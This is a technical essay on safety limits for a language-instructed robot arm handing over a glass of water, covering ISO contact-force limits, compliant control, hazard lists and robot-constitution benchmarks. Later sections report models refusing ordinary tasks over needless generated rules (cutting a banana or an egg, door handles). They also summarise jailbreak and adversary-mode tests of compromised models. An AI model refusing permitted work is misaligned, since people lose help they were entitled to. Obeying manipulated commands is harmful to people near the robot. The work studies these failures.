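An ordinary tumbler can withstand far more than 5.6 N, but a thin plastic cup that buckles at 5 N (again an illustrative value) limits acceleration to 3.5 m/s², regardless of the person's instruction.

Stopping can require more grip force than lifting. If the shoulder joint brakes at 10 rad/s² while the glass is 0.7 m away and moving down, the glass decelerates at 7 m/s² and each finger must apply 6.3 N. A gripper set to 5.6 N for the lift would let the glass slip. A protective stop may brake even harder, so the grip force has to be enough for the hardest stop the arm can make while holding the glass.

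The robot rarely knows m and μ_f in advance. *Physical AI* points out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass and friction uncertain. The arm can weigh the glass by lifting it slowly and measuring the extra torque, but friction is harder to measure without letting something slip. If condensation has halved the coefficient to 0.2, just holding the glass takes 7.4 N. Touch sensors can help detect a slip, but their signal strength isn't a direct measure of force, and a closed gripper doesn't prove that the grasp is secure. A cautious specification uses the lowest plausible friction and requires a check that the glass can withstand the resulting grip force.

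### From a force limit to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes two kinds of contact between robots and people, defined in the parts of the specification reproduced on the site Certifico. In quasi-static contact, the robot can clamp a body part against something else. In transient contact, the body part can recoil or pull away. For example, the contact is quasi-static if the robot's forearm pins a person's hand to the table, and transient if it knocks the hand aside.

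The permitted force is usually twice as high for a brief impact as for longer contact. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives 280 N during the first half second of an impact and 140 N after that. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists limits for 29 points on the body and doubles them for a free impact everywhere except on the skull, forehead and face.

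A controller cannot command an impact force directly, but it can limit the speed beforehand. The model in ISO/TS 15066 represents the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the give of the tissue. When they meet at relative speed v, the energy of their relative motion goes into compressing the spring:

½ m_red v² = F² / 2k

Here k is the stiffness of the body part and m_red is the reduced mass, which combines the robot's effective mass m_R with the body part's mass m_H:

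1/m_red = 1/m_R + 1/m_H

Solving for v with the permitted force F_max gives the speed limit:

v_max = F_max / √(k m_red)

The specification sets m_R to the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. With the 0.3 kg glass and an illustrative 16 kg of moving parts, m_R is 8.3 kg. The table applies the formula to this arm. The chest and face values come from *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023), with the chest's force limit doubled for a free impact. A pinned hand cannot move away, so its mass counts as infinite.

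| Contact | Force limit | Stiffness | Body mass | Permitted relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand pinned to the table | 140 N | 75 N/mm | Infinite | 0.18 m/s |
| Chest, free to move back | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.68 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s |

A handover at 0.5 m/s is therefore acceptable if the arm bumps the person's chest, but almost three times the limit if it traps a hand against the table. These limits are relative speeds, so if the person is reaching for the glass at 0.2 m/s, the arm has to move 0.2 m/s slower. The model's speed limit for the face is low, but it should not be used as a design target. DGUV wants the layout to exclude all contact with the head, and rules out contact with the eyes and larynx under any circumstances. The robot should bring the glass in low over the table, well below the chin.

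Besides the force limits, there are pressure limits, which matter when the contact area is small. The limit for the back of the non-dominant hand in a clamping contact is 190 N/cm². If a hard edge of the gripper touches the hand over 0.6 cm² (an illustrative area), the contact reaches this limit at 114 N, below the force limit of 140 N, and the permitted speed falls to about 0.14 m/s. An even smaller area counts as sharp, and the model gives no limit for sharp objects such as a broken glass. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* states that ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot.

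### Measured forces

Researchers disagree about whether the formula is too strict or too lax. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls its speed limit severely conservative, partly because it treats the collision as fully inelastic and ignores the direction of contact. The effective mass behind the higher speed limits in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* does take direction into account. For a push along the unit vector u, it follows from

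1/m_u = uᵀ J(q) M⁻¹(q) J(q)ᵀ u

Contact forces measured on physical robots can differ widely from the ISO formula's predictions. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two collaborative arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a force-measuring device 934 times, varying the speed, the height and the distance from the base. For the KUKA at 0.30 m/s, the ISO formula predicts about 260 N everywhere. Their equation, fitted to the measurements, gives about 420 N at a low point 0.56 m from the base and about 200 N at a higher point 0.86 m from the base. A speed limit set from the formula would therefore allow far too much force at the first point and be needlessly slow at the second. The experiment covers only two arms, downward motion and a device fixed to the table, so its numbers don't transfer to our arm, but it shows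 that we cannot certify a workspace with the formula alone.

The same experiment showed that the two kinds of contact can be hard to distinguish. Both arms descended onto the device as if to clamp a hand. The UR10e's controller made it bounce off after a brief contact, whereas the KUKA stayed in contact and oscillated. Svarny and colleagues conclude that the higher limit of 280 N could apply to the UR10e, which would let it move at 0.36 m/s in one position where the formula for clamping allows 0.13 m/s. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how engineers interpret the specification, finds four ways to interpret a contact that is constrained but very short. A requirement should state which interpretation it uses, since the choice can double the permitted speed.

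The limits are also less firm than they look in a table. The pressure values come from a study of 100 people, and DGUV explains that each is the third quartile of the pressures at which pain began. On the usual definition of a quartile, about three quarters of the measured thresholds were at or below the limit, so most people would feel some pain before the robot exceeded it. The force values come from a review of 180 publications and mark the point where minor injuries begin. Fraunhofer IFF (2021) has since tested more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressing device and calculated new force and pressure limits for all 29 body points.

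DGUV's remedy is to measure the actual application with a spring-backed sensor, but two of its rules are awkward for language-instructed robots. First, only safety-rated limits on speed and force count during the measurement, so the test must use the highest speed the safety system allows, even if a vision-language-action model happens to move the arm gently. Second, the operator must repeat the measurements after a program change, and an arm that plans a new motion for every sentence in effect changes its program with each request. The practical course is therefore to measure the worst motion that the safety limits permit, at the worst places in the workspace.

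### Which standard applies

In February 2025, ISO published new editions of its two main robot standards, ISO 10218-1 for the industrial robot itself and ISO 10218-2 for the complete application around it. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the content of ISO/TS 15066, including its force and pressure limits, is now part of ISO 10218-2. On 7 September 2026, the EU listed the European versions as harmonised standards under its Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume its product meets the legal requirements they cover.

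ISO 10218-2 also requires a reduced-speed function capped at 250 mm/s. By the formula above, our arm moving at that speed would press a pinned hand with about 197 N, which exceeds the 140 N limit, so "reduced speed" in a data sheet doesn't mean the arm is safe to touch.

ISO/TS 15066 remains available as a separate document. Since June 2025, ISO has listed it as published but due for revision (ISO, 2016). ISO abandoned an earlier project to revise it. Specifications written before 2025 usually cite ISO/TS 15066, but new ones should cite ISO 10218-2:2025 and use its limits.

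None of these documents covers a robot arm in a home kitchen. ISO (2025) excludes household consumer products and service robots that the public can reach from the scope of ISO 10218-2, and ISO/TS 15066 applies only to industrial robots, although its principles may be useful elsewhere. The standard for service robots is ISO 13482. In mid-2026, ISO still listed the successor to the 2014 edition as a final draft awaiting approval, but a webinar from the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to an EN ISO 13482:2026, so anyone writing a contract should check which edition is current. Another standard, ISO 25874, is meant to set requirements common to industrial and service robots, but ISO had only a working draft in April 2026.

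Which standard applies therefore depends on where the table is. In a workshop closed to the public, the arm can fall under ISO 10218-2. In a home, the starting point is ISO 13482, and an engineer who borrows the industrial force limits must justify them for the people who live there. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* stresses that acceptable limits depend on the user; contact near a premature infant's head, for example, needs evidence specific to that case.

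### Compliant control

A conventional position controller pushes harder and harder until the arm reaches its target, which is dangerous if a hand is in the way. Impedance control makes the arm behave like a spring and damper instead. The end effector's force is then

F = K (x_d − x) + D (ẋ_d − ẋ)

where x is its position, x_d the target, K the stiffness and D the damping. With a stiffness of 500 N/m, a target 5 cm beyond the point of contact produces a steady push of 25 N. At 5,000 N/m the push would be 250 N. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, note that learned policies for contact tasks can set forces and stiffnesses as well as positions.

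Softness alone does not limit the force, because the policy can keep moving the target. If it places x_d 30 cm behind the person's hand, even the soft arm pushes with 150 N. The controller must therefore also limit the distance between target and gripper:

|x_d − x| ≤ F_max / K

With a stiffness of 500 N/m and an illustrative force limit of 60 N, the target may be at most 12 cm ahead of the arm. This bound applies only to a steady push, because the damping term can add force while the arm or the target is moving.

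A soft arm is also less accurate. If the controller doesn't compensate for the weight of the object, the gripper sags by about 6 mm with the 0.3 kg glass and about 4 cm with the 2 kg bottle, which could bring the bottle down on the laptop's screen. One solution is to raise the stiffness during transport and lower it near the person, which is the idea behind variable impedance control.

Compliance does little to soften the first moments of an impact. The controller's spring is far softer than the tissue of a hand (500 N/m against 75,000 N/m), but the arm's mass still arrives at full speed. At 0.5 m/s, our arm carries about 1.0 joule of kinetic energy, while a pinned hand can absorb only 0.13 joules before the force reaches 140 N. The 2023 energy-tank framework addresses this by limiting energy directly. An energy tank is a budget kept in software. The controller subtracts the energy it puts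 into motion from the tank, and may not add more when the tank is empty. The framework also addresses a danger that the ISO formula doesn't cover, in which the arm becomes unstable on contact and strikes repeatedly.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* makes a related criticism of compliant controllers in general. Their guarantees usually concern stability or energy and say nothing about an injury threshold. The paper therefore recommends adding an explicit force constraint and measures the remaining margin as

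ρ_F = 1 − F_c / F_c,max

where F_c is the contact force. The margin is 0.5 at half the permitted force and negative once the robot exceeds it. A controller could keep this margin positive with the same kind of barrier condition that protects a joint limit, but unlike a joint angle, F_c depends on tissue and geometry that the robot can only estimate.

### Detecting a contact

An arm without a sensitive skin can still detect a touch from the torques in its joints. The controller calculates the torque that the current motion should need and subtracts it from the measured one:

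τ_ext ≈ τ_measured − [M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + G(q)]

If the remainder exceeds a threshold at any joint, the controller treats it as contact and stops the arm or backs it away. Some arms measure torque with a sensor in each joint, while others estimate it from motor current.

Errors in the model are indistinguishable from contact. The 2 kg bottle adds 13.7 N·m at the shoulder, so an arm with a 10 N·m threshold and a model that omits the bottle would report a collision as soon as it lifted it. Noise in the torque and acceleration signals also sets a minimum for the threshold. A higher threshold avoids false alarms but misses real pushes, particularly near the base. A threshold of 25 N·m corresponds to 36 N if the contact is 0.7 m from the joint's axis, but to 250 N if it is 0.1 m away.

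*Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* relied on this conversion. With a KUKA LBR iiwa set to stop at 25 N·m and a lever of 0.8 m, the paper calculates a collision force of 31.25 N, well under the 65 N permitted on the face, and considers close cooperation safe. The calculation is right for a slow push but can be badly wrong for an impact, as measurements by Svarny and colleagues on the same type of arm show. At 0.30 m/s, 0.8 m from the base and close to table height, their fitted equations give a peak force of about 250 N with a threshold of 30 N·m and only slightly less, about 240 N, with a threshold of 10 N·m.

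The reason is time. In the two-mass model, the force on a pinned hand peaks after

t = (π/2) √(m_red / k)

which is about 17 milliseconds for our arm. A controller that runs 1,000 times a second gets 17 cycles in which to notice the contact, confirm that it isn't noise, and reverse a moving arm. Svarny and colleagues think that the robots' reactions probably did shape the force even during this first phase, but the small effect of the threshold suggests that the arm's speed beforehand mattered much more. Detection is better suited to limiting how long the arm goes on pressing. The specification should therefore derive the speed limit near people as if detection did not exist, and set the detection threshold separately for sustained contact.

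The arm's response to a detected contact also needs a requirement. If the arm stops and locks its brakes, it may keep a hand pinned to the table. DGUV requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the brakes. Backing away frees the hand sooner, but a sudden retreat at the deceleration limits worked out above can shake the glass out of the gripper or spill water on the laptop. One workable rule is for the arm to retrace its path with the gripper closed and the glass upright, braking no harder than the grip allows unless the measured force still exceeds the clamping limit.

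## Writing down the harms to avoid

A rule that keeps the glass upright while the arm retreats is already a matter of task safety, because it is based on the judgment that water on the laptop is a harm. Someone who knows the room has to list such harms.

Each entry on the list needs five parts: the hazard (a situation that could cause harm), who or what it would harm, how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and the condition under which the rule applies.

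### A list for the glass of water

The table gives four entries for the handover, with the rule that follows from each. The distances and probabilities are illustrative, and each probability assumes that the robot ignores the rule.

| Hazard | Who or what is harmed | Severity | Chance per handover | Condition | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water spills on the laptop | The laptop and its owner's data | Moderate | 1 in 200 | The container is open and may hold liquid, and electronics are on the table | Keep the glass at least 15 cm to the side of the laptop |
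| The robot hands over a cracked glass | The person's hand or mouth | Moderate | 1 in 5,000 | The glass has a visible crack, or has hit something since anyone checked it | Put it down out of reach and tell the person |
| The arm or glass hits the face | Eyes and teeth | Severe | 1 in 10,000 | A person's head is within the arm's reach | Stay below chin height and at least 30 cm from the head |
| The robot leaves the glass at the table's edge | Feet and floor | Minor | 1 in 100 | The robot puts the glass down instead of handing it over | Set the whole base at least 10 cm from the edge |

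At 20 handovers a day, these chances would mean about 36 wet laptops a year and less than one blow to the face. The wet laptop therefore ranks first by frequency, and the blow to the face ranks first by severity. A common compromise is to multiply probability by severity, which requires someone to choose a number for how bad each harm is. The two hazards rank equally if a blow to the face is 50 times as bad as a wet laptop. Most people would probably set the ratio much higher, which puts the blow to the face first.

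The condition is usually the hardest part to write. Without one, the first entry would stop the robot from carrying an empty cup past the laptop. The robot must also be able to tell whether the condition holds. A camera may miss a crack on the far side of the glass, so the second entry also applies if the glass has been knocked since the last check. The first entry uses the wording "may hold liquid" because still water in a clear glass is hard to see, and the robot should assume the glass is full until it has evidence otherwise.

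Unlike the others, the last entry describes a harm that may happen after the robot has finished. The glass may fall ten minutes later, when the person moves an elbow. A safety check that ends when the gripper opens would miss this, so the rule has to cover the state of the table afterward as well as the robot's motion.

### Engineers and standards as sources of rules

An engineer would usually compile such a list by going through the task and asking what could go wrong at each step. The robot might pick up the wrong glass, grip it too weakly or let go before the person has hold of it. This works well for one task in one room, but our arm accepts any sentence, and an analysis of "hand me the glass" doesn't cover other requests, such as "hand me the scissors".

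Safety standards cover more robots but in less detail. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) bases five rules for a humanoid robot on ISO 10218-2:2025. The robot must slow down when a person comes near, stop when they come closer, stop if its camera disconnects, shut down when its battery is low, and stay inside a set boundary. All five would suit our arm with small changes, but none would keep the glass away from the laptop. The paper puts rules such as "do not hand the tool blade-first" in a separate class because no sensor directly measures the property that triggers them.

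The standards leave the job of listing harms to whoever sets up the robot. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, a commentary on robot regulation, points out that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 dropped the term "collaborative robot" and made collaboration a property of the application. A certified arm therefore doesn't come with a finished list of harms.

### ASIMOV and robot constitutions

A third option is to have a model write the rules. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). They use "robot constitution" to mean a list of rules in ordinary language that precedes every request in the model's prompt. They also introduced ASIMOV, a set of test questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation.

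The rules and many of the questions came from one process, which started with harmless pictures from videos of robots and people doing chores in homes and offices. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed a dangerous addition to each picture, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator added it. Gemini then invented several contexts for the new picture, wrote good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

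Other questions came from US hospital reports of 338,265 injury cases from 2023. The researchers had Gemini turn these cases into situations with safe and unsafe actions, and balanced the types of injury so that common ones did not dominate. A third group consists of ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. The whole collection has about 2.9 million instructions, but only 2,273 are used for evaluation, and 1,140 of those have human labels.

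The best method for turning thousands of rules into a constitution went through them one by one and added a rule only if the constitution did not already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict. In a further process, called auto-amending, a model repeatedly generated a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule to cover it. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law bars a robot from injuring a human, which would rule out surgery, so the process changed it to allow for minimising harm.

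The researchers measured agreement with people as the share of instructions on which the model's verdict matched the human label. With a constitution, the model had to say whether the instruction violated it. Without one, the model had to say whether the instruction was undesirable. They also ran everything in an "adversary" mode, which imitates a compromised model. Here the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still follow its constitution strictly. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

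| Constitution | Characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about a "good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% | 74.5% |
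| The same 128 rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two modes. For a model that nobody has tampered with, the winning constitution raised agreement by only 4.1 percentage points, slightly less than the two-line constitution did. Even this gain is uncertain, because the model without a constitution was given a vaguer question. The exact order near the top means little, because the researchers compared 339 constitutions using 1,140 labels, and sampling error alone is at least two points either way.

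The benefit is much clearer in adversary mode. A specific rule, such as one to stay inside a fence, leaves little room for a distorted idea of what is good. But the winning constitution is as long as a short novel. Few owners would read it before approving it, and including it in every prompt slows the model down.

Sermanet and colleagues also tested a constitution as a second check on commands from a model that an attacker had manipulated. In seven driving situations, a separate model with 24 amended rules identified every dangerous command. Without any rules, the same model also identified them all once its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned it about attempts to pass the situation off as fiction. Much of the protection may therefore come from having a second model check the command, with or without rules.

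An agreement rate counts every mistake equally, whether the model forbids slicing a banana or allows a knife near a hand. Sinha and colleagues call for safety metrics that separate failures by severity. ASIMOV-2.0, the successor benchmark, partly does this.

### Later versions and newer models

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues built ASIMOV-2.0 around questions that closely match the columns of a hazard list (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, 2025). For each of 319 written scenarios, a model must name the most likely injury, rate its severity, say whether a proposed action raises or lowers the risk, and rate the severity again after the action. Five people answered the same questions, and the researchers dropped scenarios where their answers differed too much.

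GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right injury 92.3% of the time on average and correctly judged whether it was highly severe 88.7% of the time. They did worse at predicting the effects of actions, with top scores of 74% for whether an action changes the risk and 66% for the severity afterwards. A robot depends heavily on these predictions, since it has to know what moving a glass of water will do as well as that water can damage a laptop.

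Another part of the benchmark gave models a picture and a physical limit of the robot, such as a maximum payload, and asked them to point at objects the robot could safely handle. The researchers based these limits partly on ISO 10218-1 and ISO/TS 15066. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke the limit. Mistakes about the gripper were especially common. Further training on just 200 examples brought a Gemini robotics model's violation rate below that of all the others, so this weakness seems fairly easy to reduce.

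These models are now more than a year old. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 along with ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that direct a robot through other programs. According to Google DeepMind, it measures whether the model refuses tasks that break operating limits, triggers a protective stop when a person comes too close or hardware fails, withholds tasks that the vision-language-action model probably can't do, and asks a human when an instruction or scene is unclear. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the release's reasoning model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people. The model also halted a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

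Google DeepMind does not present any of this as a guarantee. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, including those where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Read literally, that could rule out everyday tasks such as carrying water past a laptop.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November with ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of resistance to prompts designed to get around a robot's safety rules. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), the company reported 99.5% resistance for Gemini 4 Argon. That is a strong result, but it concerns deliberate attacks, not ordinary requests like the one for water.

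### Gaps in the list

Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all the common-sense constraints a general-purpose robot needs. For instance, an instruction to clean the kitchen implies a rule against mixing bleach and ammonia, but few people would think to write that down for a robot that hands out drinks. One response is to end the list with a general rule, such as "avoid actions that could hurt someone", and rely on the model to apply it. Another is to add an entry after every near miss.

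Adding an entry doesn't help if the robot cannot perceive the hazard. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), an AI agent wrote its own operating rules from experience, using only facts that its tools reported. The tools gave the position of the gripper's tip, but part of the finger hung 12 mm lower. In six of seven unsafe episodes, the agent had moved the tip to 12 mm above the table, and the finger touched the table as the gripper closed. A rule could have required more clearance, but the agent had no way to find out how much was needed. An engineer could have quickly measured it. The list is therefore more useful if each entry names the sensor that detects the condition and says what the robot should assume if none does.

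### Rules that conflict

The person might lean forward beside the laptop, so that the arm can reach their hand only by passing over the keyboard or close to their head. The first rule in the table forbids one route and the third forbids the other. Sermanet and colleagues recall Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place ends up circling it because the order and the danger cancel out. An arm with two equally weighted rules could similarly hover between the routes, holding the glass.

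The simplest remedy is to rank the rules, with injury above property damage. But under a strict ranking, the robot must take the keyboard route, with a 1-in-200 chance of ruining the laptop, even to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of injury from passing the head slowly. Setting a threshold below which a risk of injury no longer overrides everything else avoids this, but somebody has to justify the threshold. It is often better to give the robot a third option, such as putting the glass down on the near side of the laptop, well away from the edge, and saying where it is.

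### The same act in different settings

Sermanet and colleagues wrote several contexts for each picture because whether an action is appropriate can depend on the robot's job. Their example is grasping a chainsaw to cut off a table leg, which is sensible for a demolition robot but alarming for a robot butler clearing the dining table. Their rules still led to mistakes in live tests. A model that checked instructions over a video call did not allow someone to cut a banana, because its constitution protected fragile items. Another generated rule told the robot to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which would make a household robot nearly useless but might suit a hospital.

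The researchers therefore don't recommend a single constitution for all robots, and want people to review and edit the rules for each site. For our table, they might add that the laptop is waterproof, or that the person cannot see well and needs the glass placed in their hand.

### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Some disputes remain even when everyone agrees on the facts. The same video-call model generated an objection to cutting an egg on the grounds that the egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues do not treat this as simply an error, since some people do object to using animals for food. They suggest that the people who will live or work with a robot vote on its rules, and that rules with broad agreement everywhere form a shared base.

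Voting does not settle who should bear a risk. If the laptop belongs to a colleague who has left the room, the thirsty person may accept a risk that the owner would refuse. A reasonable rule is that people may accept risks to themselves and their own property, but not to other people or their property. The robot would then need to know whose laptop it is, or assume it belongs to someone else.

The benchmarks provide little evidence about such cases. Jindal and colleagues got more reliable answers by dropping scenarios on which people disagreed. A high score on the remaining scenarios shows that a model can handle harms that most people recognise, but not that it can handle the contested entries on a list.

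### Harm from refusing or stopping

A robot that does nothing can also cause harm. If the person needs the water to swallow urgent medication, a refusal could be worse than a wet laptop. Stopping halfway can leave the open glass above the keyboard. The list should therefore include refusal as a hazard, with a severity that depends on why the person is asking, and should specify a safe way to end each task early.

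Current models struggle with this balance. On a physical robot, Zhu and colleagues asked four of them (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) to move a cleaver around a person's hand and to hand someone a small knife. None of them completed either task safely. The researchers saw the models act more cautiously around people than in simulation, where the two GPT models rarely declined such tasks. In two trials with the researchers' safety system, the arm rose and the model then declined to continue. Handing over a knife is risky, but kitchen helpers do it every day, and a robot that can't do it safely is of limited use to someone who can't reach the knife drawer.

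A robot can avoid some refusals by asking a person for help, but Sinha and colleagues warn that asking too often overwhelms its operators and causes delays. For the glass, one question, such as "Shall I put it down to the left of the laptop?", is probably acceptable, but five questions per drink are too many.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

The main argument for fixed rules is that a separate program can enforce them whatever the model decides. Kim and colleagues argue that safety training inside a model, however good, puts no barrier between a bad decision and the motors. An experiment by the group Robocurve, reported by Popular AI (2026) in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, supports their argument. Robocurve gave three AI policies control of real two-armed robots and asked for five deliberately hazardous tasks. The policies explicitly refused only 22 times in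 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. One of the three policies, GPT-6 Astra, also failed to hand over a knife safely in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. A model's agreement to do a task is therefore weak evidence that the task is safe.

The argument for judgement is that fixed rules cannot anticipate every situation. Sinha and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that the formal methods behind collision avoidance often fall short when safety depends on meaning. For example, whether a robot may switch off a building's electricity depends on whether maintenance is under way. They conclude that a general-purpose robot's safeguards may need an understanding as broad as the robot's own. Kim and colleagues accept part of this, since a physical safety filter cannot tell when context makes handing over a knife dangerous. The banana example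 also supports using judgement, because the rule about fragile items was reasonable but was applied in a silly way.

Much of this disagreement disappears if the model determines whether a condition holds and a fixed program enforces the corresponding restriction. In our list, the model would determine whether the container may hold liquid and whether the object beside it is a laptop. The program would then keep the container 15 cm away from the laptop, and no later model output could reduce that distance. If the model's output is uncertain, the program should treat the condition as met.

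This arrangement suits some entries better than others. The rules about the head and the table's edge need only positions, so they can be entirely fixed. The rule about cracked glass depends on the model's judgement throughout, because no program can enforce it until something has recognised the crack. The arrangement also makes the robot more cautious overall, and somebody must be able to correct a model that mistakes a chopping board for a laptop. The person at the table can make corrections to entries that concern property, but whoever is responsible for the installation should control the distance to the head, rather than a user who may be in a hurry.

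## Why an instruction does not fix these limits

The instruction "Quickly hand me that glass of water" contains no distance, speed or force, so a program that keeps the glass 15 cm from the laptop must get that distance from someone other than the person who gave the instruction. Ma and colleagues attribute this to language itself, writing that the three requirements "are difficult to express purely in semantic space". They seem to mean the level of words and plans, as opposed to geometry, forces and contact.

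The claim that an instruction does not fix these limits mixes up whether a sentence can state a limit, whether the robot can work out the limit from the sentence it receives, and whether the robot obeys a limit once it is stated. "Press with at most 10 N" shows that a sentence can state a limit. It doesn't explain where the 10 N came from, and a robot that cannot measure force may still press with 30 N.

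### Stating a limit in words

An English sentence can state a kinematic or dynamic limit, so the claim, taken literally, is wrong for these limits. One example is "Keep the elbow below 2.62 radians per second." Another is "do not exceed 5 N on cable", which Zhang and colleagues give in their survey of contact tasks as a limit that a system must turn into a formal force constraint. Ma and colleagues support their claim by pointing out that methods for translating language into formal specifications usually rely on rules written by experts. That is a fair complaint, but it shows only that the numbers come from outside the sentence.

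Stating a force limit completely takes more words than people expect. "At most 10 N" doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each finger or to both together, to a brief peak or a steady push, and to the glass or the person's hand. An engineer can specify these details in another two sentences, but someone who wants a drink won't include them in the request.

The difficulty with harms is turning an instruction into a precise rule. Everyone understands "Don't get water on my laptop", but no program can check it until somebody decides how close is too close and whether a drop of condensation counts. Each decision also loses part of the meaning. A robot that stays 16 cm from the laptop but drips on the laptop's power supply follows the rule and still does what the speaker wanted to prevent.

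These limits are hard to put into an instruction for different reasons. A joint limit is already an inequality, but people seldom state it because few know that the robot's elbow has one. A harm is easy to state, but turning it into an inequality takes judgement. Force limits fall in between, since anyone can say "10 N" and a sensor can check it, but choosing the number requires knowledge of the glass.

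### What "quickly" leaves open

Suppose the glass has to travel 0.6 m from rest to rest, speeding up evenly for the first half of the way and braking evenly for the second. The acceleration for a distance d and a total time T is then

a = 4d / T²

A handover needs an acceleration of about 0.27 m/s² if it takes three seconds, 2.4 m/s² if it takes one second, and 9.6 m/s² if it takes half a second. People could reasonably call any of these quick. Halving the time quadruples the acceleration, so a modest disagreement about what "quickly" means becomes a large disagreement about acceleration. Ma and colleagues list vague modifiers among the mismatches between language and action, and expect robots to respond to them either too aggressively or too cautiously. "Quickly" can also mean "before you do anything else", in which case the arm should start at once and move at its usual pace.

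Which acceleration is safe depends on how full the glass is. When a level glass of radius r accelerates steadily, the water rises at one wall by

Δh = r a / g

In a glass with a radius of 3.5 cm and 5 mm of space below the rim (illustrative numbers), the water reaches the rim at an acceleration of about 1.4 m/s². With 4 cm of space, it takes about 11 m/s². Sloshing lowers both thresholds. The one-second handover therefore spills the full glass but not the half-empty one, although the instruction, the path and the glass are the same.

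Control engineers write this dependence as

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

where s is the state of the robot and its surroundings and a is now the action, not the acceleration. Ma and colleagues conclude that no single translation from words to actions is safe in every state. They are right about actions, but the argument is weaker for limits. "Keep the water below the rim" applies to both glasses, and only the acceleration that follows from it changes. A specification can therefore state the condition once, provided that the robot can estimate how full the glass is.

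The limits also depend on the robot's body. Under the impact formula in ISO/TS 15066, the arm with 16 kg of moving parts may move at up to 0.18 m/s toward a hand that it could pin to the table, while an arm with 2 kg of moving parts may move at up to 0.45 m/s. The request does not specify which arm will carry it out.

Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) came across this problem by accident in *Butter-Bench*. They put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot that had to deliver butter. The models chose among simple actions, such as driving a set distance, going to a point on a map, taking a photo or sending a message. Each of six models attempted six tasks five times each. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, Claude Opus 4.1 completed 37% and GPT-5 completed 30%. Three people operating the same robot with the same tools averaged 95%.

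During testing, the robot headed down stairs until the researchers told the model that the robot had wheels. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, made the opposite mistake and declined to fetch butter because it had no arms, even though the prompt described the robot's body. Identifying the danger did not always prevent an accident either. When a model tried to warn people about the stairs, it steered the robot closer to take a picture and drove it over the edge.

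Sharrock and colleagues think it is impractical to describe every physical constraint of a more complex robot to a model. That is probably true of everything the body cannot do in a given room, but much less true of joint limits, which the controller can enforce even if no language model is given them.

### What speakers leave out

People rarely say what they expect the listener to know. Someone who asks for a glass of water doesn't add "and don't let go until I'm holding it". One Butter-Bench task similarly required the robot to wait until the user confirmed taking the butter. The models waited in 10% of runs, and the human operators in 67%. Grok 4 once sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery.

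*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFEL, a framework that tests language models on written household scenarios. In 541 scenarios, the command is malicious, such as dropping a heavy vase on a glass table. In 402 others, the command is ordinary, but the room description includes a hazard that the command does not mention, such as a live wire next to a kettle the robot must switch on. A model should refuse the malicious commands, accept the ordinary ones, and deal with the hazard before finishing the task. The scenarios are written in PDDL, a planning language that states what must be true before each action and what becomes true after it. A program steps through the model's plan and reports the first condition that fails.

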